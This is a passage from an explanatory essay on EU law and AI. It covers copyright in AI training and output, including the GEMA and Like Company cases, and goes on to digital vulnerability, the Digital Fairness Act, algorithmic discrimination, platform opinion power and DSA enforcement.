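Suppose a Dutch photographer opts out of AI training, but a company copies her pictures in Japan to train an image model and then offers the model in the EU. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens normally decides whether it was lawful. Quintais notes that Japanese law appears to leave considerable room for lawful training. The photographer would therefore probably lose a claim about the training. Under recital 106 of the AI Act, however, the company should respect her opt-out wherever the training took place. This is meant to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU through lower copyright standards elsewhere.

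Quintais objects that this extends EU copyright rules to conduct that EU copyright law does not govern. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. He developed the point in a June 2025 policy brief, *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, and warned that the uncertainty could hinder the development and adoption of AI in Europe.

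The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published the brief and received support for the project from Meta and Google. Both companies offer AI models in the EU and would benefit from Quintais's reading whenever they train models outside it. Their support is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not refute it. Quintais declared that he had done the research with academic independence, and he had already discussed the recital's reach in his January article.

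Defenders of the recital can reply that it sets a condition for access to the EU market. A foreign toy maker must meet EU safety rules to sell toys in the EU, although EU law does not govern its factory. Similarly, the Commission would be deciding which models may be sold in Europe, not punishing the copying in Japan. Article 53 gives this reply some support, because it does not expressly limit the duty to respect opt-outs to copying inside the EU.

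The comparison with toys is imperfect because toy safety rules concern the toy itself, while an opt-out concerns how the developer obtained its material and may make no difference that a buyer would notice. But EU lawmakers can also set conditions on how a product is made. The stronger objection is that they put the explicit statement in a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot create a duty on its own, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could fine a provider on this basis.

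At the *Like Company* hearing in March 2026, Szpunar asked Google where training took place and which law applied to it, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. If the Court follows his advice to leave training aside, it will leave these questions for another case.

### Works that a model has memorised

At the second stage, Quintais asks whether a model can memorise so much of a work that the model itself contains a copy. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that it can. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was an act of copying. It held that the mining exception did not cover such copies, because they go beyond what analysing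 the data requires. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who typed the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

The ruling supports part of Dornis's conclusion without adopting his theory. The court accepted that copying to assemble training data can be text and data mining, and objected only to what remained in the model afterwards. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues instead that memorisation is an unintentional error that developers can treat as incidental. That argument is more persuasive for a stray sentence than for lyrics that a model reproduces on request. However, the Munich reasoning does not imply that a model is a copy of everything in its training data, and proving memorisation work by work would be laborious.

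The reasoning could also weaken the territorial defence. If a model contains a copy of a song, a company that stores the model on a server in Germany makes a copy in Germany, wherever it trained the model. The song's owner would then have a claim under EU copyright law without relying on recital 106. The photographer in the earlier example would benefit only if the model had memorised her pictures.

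### Chatbot answers about the news

*Like Company* is mainly about output. When a user asks a question, Gemini can look up web pages and use them to write its answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so it can summarise an article it never trained on. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right in the 2019 directive over the online use of press publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

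Its example is an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool and public objections to it, neither of which appeared in the article (Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

Szpunar proposes that the publisher's right protects only an article's form of expression, not the facts in it. A chatbot can infringe the right by obtaining the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or by reproducing the article's expression in its answer so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

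He rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. But according to Rijo, he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe the right. Because a chatbot may freely repeat facts, the test would give publishers little protection against losing readers who only want the facts. However, protecting those facts would give the first newspaper to report a story control over the news itself.

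Quintais had doubted that a model provider's copyright policy under Article 53 could effectively govern output, because infringing output often appears only after another company has built the model into a chatbot. Szpunar's approach makes the chatbot's provider responsible under the directive, so publishers would not need to rely on the AI Act.

The European Copyright Society, an association of scholars, urged the Court to be cautious with the case (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

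### How creators might be paid

Quintais concludes that the present rules are inadequate to secure fair remuneration for authors and performers. An opt-out lets a rights holder refuse permission or ask for payment, but it does not oblige anyone to buy a licence. The rights holder is often a publisher or record company, which may keep most of the licensing income. A creator who has not opted out has no claim to payment for training that Article 4 covers.

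He emphasizes collective licensing and collective bargaining, which can build on existing law. A collecting society could license the works of thousands of illustrators at once and distribute the income, and creators could negotiate together over their share. An AI company would then not have to find each illustrator. But the company will pay only if it needs the licence, and it may not need one if it trains abroad or can do without the works.

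Bargaining power is a further difficulty. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found this to be true. If a single publisher cannot bargain effectively, a single illustrator is even less likely to succeed, which strengthens the case for acting collectively.

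Quintais also assesses two proposals that would need new legislation, though he does not put forward a reform of his own:

- Under statutory licensing, the law would permit training and require AI companies to pay for it. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia have proposed a remuneration right of this kind. Creators would not have to negotiate for permission, but those who object to AI training on principle could lose the power to refuse.
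- Under a levy on AI output, companies would pay because their systems produce substitutes for human work. Martin Senftleben, also of IViR, has proposed this. Nobody would have to prove which works a company copied or in which country, but for the same reason the money could not closely follow the use of individual works.

The levy deals best with training outside the EU, because it depends on what a company sells in Europe. Collective licensing is easier to start now, but its value depends on how well the opt-out works.

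A Belgian case, *Streamz*, does not concern AI training but indirectly supports the idea of a remuneration right. Belgium gives authors and performers a right to payment from online platforms and streaming services that they cannot waive and that collecting societies exercise for them. In November 2026 Szpunar advised that EU law does not in principle prevent this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026). He found some of the detailed rules unlawful and said that rights holders must remain able to allow free use.

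### Copyright in AI-assisted works

Output also raises the question of whether the person using the AI system owns copyright in the result. Bernt Hugenholtz, a former director of the institute, and Quintais addressed it in their 2021 article *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, before image generators were widely available. They derived a test with four steps from the case law of the Court of Justice:

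1. The output is a production in the literary, scientific or artistic domain.
2. It results from human intellectual effort.
3. It is original, meaning that a person made free and creative choices.
4. Those choices are expressed in the output.

Hugenholtz and Quintais look for creative choices in three phases of making a work. In the conception phase a person plans it, in the execution phase someone or something produces a first version, and in the redaction phase a person selects, edits and finishes it. An AI system may dominate the execution phase, but human choices before and after it can be enough. The person need not foresee every detail, as long as the result stays within a general creative plan.

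If someone types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into an image generator and accepts the first result, the image belongs to the artistic domain and involved a little human effort. But the prompt contains only an idea and a general style, while the system determined the composition, the colours and the shape of the waves. The image therefore most likely fails the third and fourth steps, and anyone may copy it.

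The Municipal Court in Prague reached a similar result in 2023. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of hands signing a contract, and a law firm copied the picture onto its website. The court found that he had not proved he was the picture's author, and regarded the prompt as at most an idea, which copyright does not protect.

Now suppose an illustrator sketches the lighthouse scene, generates dozens of versions to match the sketch, combines the sky of one with the sea of another, repaints the tower and adjusts the light. She makes creative choices in the conception and redaction phases that are visible in the finished picture. The picture should pass all four steps, although her copyright would not cover elements that the system alone determined.

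The number of rounds is not decisive. Someone who presses "generate again" fifty times and keeps the prettiest picture has worked longer than someone who used one prompt, but has made only one simple selection. The test gives no clear point at which selection becomes creative, so courts will have to judge each case individually. They may also have trouble determining how much of an image a person made, because the finished image rarely shows this. An illustrator who wants to enforce her copyright would be wise to keep her sketches and intermediate versions.

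## Manipulation, discrimination and power over the news

The AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, requires checks for bias in high-risk systems, and requires labels on some AI-generated content. The institute's researchers have described harms in all three areas that these rules don't cover. Much of the protection therefore has to come from consumer law, equality law, data protection law and the Digital Services Act.

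### Why any consumer can be vulnerable

EU consumer law normally judges a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 makes an exception for practices that are likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them particularly vulnerable, such as children. A court then judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

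Helberger, Marijn Sax, Joanna Strycharz and Hans Micklitz (2021) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that this division no longer suits online markets. Their article draws on *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Consumer Organisation BEUC, which campaigns for stronger consumer law and partly funded the research.

Their alternative is "digital vulnerability", the idea that any consumer can be open to manipulation because of how a digital service is designed and what the company behind it knows about them. They distinguish latent vulnerability, which everyone has to some degree, from vulnerability that takes effect. A company that holds a profile of what persuades a customer has made that customer latently vulnerable, even if it never uses the profile. The unfairness begins when the company uses the profile to influence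 what the customer does.

Suppose a free language-learning app sells a subscription and counts how many days in a row each user has practised. By testing different messages, the company learns that one user is most likely to pay late in the evening, just after losing a long streak. The app then offers her a subscription that restores the streak, at a discount that ends at midnight.

She may be young, healthy and well educated, so the 2005 directive would treat her as an average consumer. Helberger and colleagues think three other things matter. The company controls the design and can keep changing it until more people pay. Its long relationship with her lets it learn more about her and makes it harder for her to leave. She also has little privacy, which is how the company found the right moment.

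Their example is Pokémon Go, a free game that earns money from very small purchases. Its developer, Niantic, collects players' locations and detailed records of how they play. According to Helberger and her co-authors, Niantic can change which creatures hatch from virtual eggs, see how this affects sales of the incubators players need to hatch them, and then announce a limited event with discounted incubators.

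### Article 5 and the language app

Article 5 of the AI Act sets a much higher threshold. One prohibition covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system also materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

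The language app would probably fall outside both prohibitions. Disappointment over a lost streak is not a social or economic situation, and the price of one subscription is hardly significant harm. The company could also deny that its technique was purposefully manipulative, because it only let the software find the offer that sold best. A gambling app that sends bonus offers to people in serious debt is a clearer case, since it exploits their economic situation and can ruin them.

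The 2021 article dealt with a narrower draft of Article 5, which mentioned only age and disability and only physical or psychological harm. Helberger and her co-authors criticised its concept of vulnerability as too limited, but they noted one advance over consumer law. Consumer law used vulnerability only as a perspective for judging a practice, whereas the draft made exploiting it part of what was forbidden. They also advised lawmakers to avoid the word "manipulation" in consumer law, because it implies intent, and an optimised design can have the same effect without intent. The word "purposefully" in the final Act creates the same difficulty.

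Data protection law helps a little. Under the GDPR, the user can object to her data being used for direct marketing, but she first has to realise that the timing of the offer was deliberate. Consumer law already forbids the offer if the midnight deadline is false, but if it is real, a court has to decide whether the practice as a whole is unfair.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a directly applicable regulation and add rules for digital services. Two of its general provisions could help the user of the language app.

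Article 10 of the proposal would forbid all traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The proposal also rewords the vulnerability test to include consumers affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" that is grave enough to impair their judgment, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

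Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. This is closer to the Amsterdam concept than a list of groups is, but vulnerability remains exceptional because the circumstances must be grave. A user who has recently been bereaved could qualify, but one who has lost a streak could not and would have to rely on Article 10.

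Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data such as health information. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not contain it. The wider ban would have come closest of all the options to covering the midnight offer.

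The proposal mostly requires an off switch for addictive features, including streaks. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares this to cookie banners, which also leave people to protect themselves. She works for European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. The respondents are not a representative sample, but someone who cannot stop using an app probably will not look for the switch.

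Six months before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, asked for a ban on designs that structurally subject users to a company's commercial interests. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that a design does not exploit consumers. The language app illustrates why, because the user sees one offer while the company has the records of the experiments that led to it.

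The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the new rules would apply only twelve months after entering into force. Until then, the 2005 directive and its average-consumer standard continue to apply.

### Does a universal category still help those most at risk?

If everyone counts as vulnerable, the word "vulnerable" may no longer identify the people who most need help. The political theorist Alyson Cole wrote that the concept had become "so broad as to obscure the needs of specific groups and individuals". Her concern has practical support in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024), which warns that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to be harmed by subscription traps and pressure selling.

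Helberger and her co-authors answer that a disposition everyone shares does not put everyone at equal risk. Some users have more technical knowledge or money than others, and different people respond to different tricks. They therefore want the law to examine what the company does, without first deciding whether the user belongs to a protected group.

The concept of digital vulnerability works well for a law that forbids a practice. A ban on exploiting people's weak moments protects both the indebted gambler and the language student, and neither has to prove membership of a group. The concept is less helpful to an authority with a small staff that must choose which of a thousand apps to investigate first. The severity of the harm and the customers' circumstances still matter for that choice and for setting fines. Such priorities are compatible with a universal rule, but the concept does not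 supply them.

It is also hard to say where persuasion becomes exploitation. Even a shop that advertises umbrellas when it rains is timing its advertising to when people are more likely to buy. The article's test is whether the seller targets a vulnerability so that people make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Much ordinary advertising also aims to change decisions, so courts would need further criteria, such as whether the company hides what it is doing or continues after signs of harm.

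### Discrimination without intent

In 2018 Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, then a researcher at the institute, wrote a study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) examined how AI can lead to unequal treatment even when nobody intends it.

One cause is biased training data. If an employer's past decisions favoured men, software trained on them will tend to favour men too. Another cause is proxy data, meaning information that stands in for a protected characteristic. A bank may train a system on twenty years of loans without including anyone's ethnic origin. The system links certain postcodes to failure to repay, and the bank starts rejecting applicants from those areas. If most of them belong to an ethnic minority, the bank disadvantages that minority.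 Deleting the postcode may not solve the problem, because income, shopping habits or first names can also indicate ethnicity.

Under equality law, this is indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the bank can justify it objectively. Zuiderveen Borgesius found several gaps in this protection. A rejected applicant sees only her own result and cannot tell how the bank treats others. The bank can argue that the postcode is a legitimate and accurate predictor, and the test for justification leaves courts much discretion. Equality law also protects only certain characteristics, and an AI system may disadvantage people because of others, such as being poor or owning a particular kind of phone.

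He found data protection law useful but incomplete. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result. The GDPR also covers only personal data, and a general pattern such as "people in this postcode repay less often" is not about an identifiable person until someone applies it. The Court of Justice later narrowed the first gap in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

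Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended that equality bodies and data protection authorities gain more technical expertise and cooperate more closely. He suggested that public bodies use systems that outsiders can audit, and introduce them with an expiry date so that somebody has to evaluate them after a few years. He thought new legislation was probably necessary, but that "regulating AI in general is not the right approach" because its uses vary too much. He proposed considering rules for each sector.

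### What the high-risk rules add

The EU adopted a general law on AI, but the law's high-risk list works partly like sector rules, because it names uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For these uses, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. Providers may process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. The bank, for example, cannot check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority without some information about ethnicity.

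Some of the other duties fall on deployers. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The rejected loan applicant could learn the main reasons for the decision, but would not automatically learn how the bank treated other applicants.

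The list also omits pricing for car insurance, though it includes pricing for life and health insurance. If a car insurer charges more in certain postcodes, the AI Act requires no check for bias, and the insurer's customers depend on equality law. EU equality law forbids racial discrimination both at work and in the sale of goods and services, but covers religion, age, disability and sexual orientation mainly at work. National laws often go further.

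None of these high-risk duties applies yet, but the postponement did not change their requirements for data governance and human oversight, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers those requirements excessive and thinks the delay gave more time without solving the problem.

Critics of strict rules can add that people discriminate too. A recruiter may reject a foreign-sounding name without noticing, and nobody can repeat that decision with only the name changed. Anyone with access to recruitment software can run that test thousands of times. If compliance costs keep employers from buying a fair system, applicants may be worse off. But software has this advantage only if someone runs the test and acts on the result, which Article 10 would require. The objection is therefore more convincing against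 paperwork that provides no information about outcomes than against the duty to look for bias.

### Platforms and opinion power

Manipulation and discrimination harm particular people, while Helberger's work on the media is about the influence a few companies can have on public debate.

Opinion power is a media company or platform's ability to influence public opinion. The idea comes from German media law, which tries to prevent any one broadcaster from gaining too much of it. *The Political Power of Platforms* (Helberger, 2020) applied the idea to social media. European policy at the time mostly treated platforms as intermediaries for other people's speech. On that view, misinformation comes from users, and the obvious remedy is to make the platform remove it, label it or show it to fewer people.

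Helberger instead regards platforms as political actors in their own right. A company that ranks the posts of millions of people already influences which subjects they discuss. If a government asks it to decide what counts as misinformation, the company gains an official reason to use that influence and build better tools for it. The rule may reduce false stories and still leave the company more powerful. She therefore thinks lawmakers should try to limit and disperse the power itself.

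Platforms have opinion power whether or not the law gives them duties, which weakens this argument. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, a decision that its management could take alone. A legal duty at least brings deadlines, appeals and auditors. The DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts and to handle complaints. These safeguards make the use of opinion power more orderly but do not reduce it, so they only partly answer Helberger.

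She had earlier suggested a less centralised approach with Jo Pierson and Thomas Poell in *Governing Online Platforms* (2018). Their model of "cooperative responsibility" divides responsibility for public values among platforms, users and public institutions. In a 2020 paper on automated content moderation, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology and three Amsterdam researchers, including Joris van Hoboken and Paddy Leerssen, warned lawmakers against relying on filters that often misjudge the context of speech. In an experiment on political targeting, Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed participants a deepfake video of a Dutch politician. It worsened attitudes towards him and, among the small group for whom they had tailored it, towards his party.

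### What a news recommender should do

News sites also use algorithms to choose what each reader sees. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Helberger argued that whether such a system is good for democracy depends on which idea of democracy one has in mind.

Suppose a city wants to build homes on a park. On a liberal view, readers decide what interests them, so the recommender shows the story only to those who follow local politics. On a participatory view, citizens should take part in public life, so everyone in the city should see the story, in a form they can understand. A deliberative recommender would add good arguments from supporters and opponents of the plan. A critical one would look for people whom the usual coverage overlooks, such as the homeless.

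These aims can conflict. The liberal recommender may leave many residents unaware of the plan, while the participatory one overrides their preferences. The framework does not rank them, and a government that imposed one model on newspapers would threaten press freedom. The framework is useful because it makes editors state their aim, so that they can measure more than clicks.

The AI Act does not classify news recommenders as high-risk. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to include the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final list left them out. Under the DSA, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendations, and very large platforms must also offer at least one option that does not use profiling. That option does not have to serve any of the four democratic aims.

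### Newsrooms that depend on AI companies

Publishers increasingly use AI for transcription, translation, summaries and recommendations, but few can build these tools themselves. In *A Nightmare to Control* (2025), Stanislaw Piasecki and Helberger examine the legal and organisational difficulties of buying journalistic AI from outside technology companies. These purchases matter for opinion power because a supplier's design choices can affect what many newspapers publish. If a hundred newsrooms use the same model to summarise political speeches, and it tends to leave out a certain kind of argument, all of their summaries may omit it.

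Most journalistic uses are not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act gives little help to a newspaper that buys a finished summarising tool. The newspaper cannot demand the documentation that an employer would receive with recruitment software. A publisher that builds its own tool on a general-purpose model is entitled to the information guaranteed by Article 53, but has no right to a stable price.

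Newspapers have long depended on suppliers for paper, printing and agency reports, and a small local paper may survive only because AI lowers its costs. Unlike a printer, however, an AI supplier can influence the words a newspaper publishes. Publishers can reduce this risk by negotiating together, by staying able to change suppliers, or by running open models themselves. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, addresses concentration in media markets and gives news media some protection when very large platforms want to remove their content. It has no general rules on contracts between newsrooms and AI suppliers.

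Article 50 of the AI Act addresses what readers know about AI content. Its duties took effect in August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*), and the extra time for older generative systems ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for providers that do not mark their output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

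The AI Act requires anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to label an AI summary that its editor has checked. This exception encourages human review, which does more for accuracy than a label would. But readers may not learn how much of a newspaper comes from an AI system, or which company supplied the system. The exception does not cover deepfakes in news reports.

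### Systemic-risk rules in practice

The DSA Observatory, a project at the institute whose leading researchers include van Hoboken and Leerssen, follows how the DSA works in practice. After three rounds of platforms' systemic risk assessments under the DSA, Albert and colleagues concluded in a brief for the Observatory that companies had largely avoided examining their own recommenders and interfaces. The assessments tended to focus on "bad actors" who post illegal or prohibited material.

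This is predictable when a company describes its own risks. A platform can report a network of fake accounts and present itself as the victim, but to report a harmful recommender it has to criticise the product that earns its money. Albert and colleagues add that the systemic-risk duties give consumers no concrete rights against platforms. A user who believes a feed has harmed her cannot use Articles 34 and 35 to demand a different design.

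On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, for three breaches that did not involve those articles. X sold its blue checkmark to anyone without meaningfully verifying who was behind the account, which the Commission considered deceptive. Its advertising archive lacked important information and was hard to use, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

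Two of the three breaches concerned information that outsiders need to study a platform. *Platform Ad Archives* (2019), by Leerssen, Helberger and colleagues, had described shortcomings in platforms' political advertising archives, including incomplete coverage and too little detail about targeting. Without usable archives and data, outsiders cannot properly check a platform's account of its own risks. The fine was therefore relevant to systemic risk, although it did not establish what a platform must do about a harmful recommender system.

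Proving such a case takes longer than showing that an archive is incomplete. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* counts four Commission investigations into TikTok since 2024 and argues that new manipulative features appear faster than regulators can deal with existing ones.
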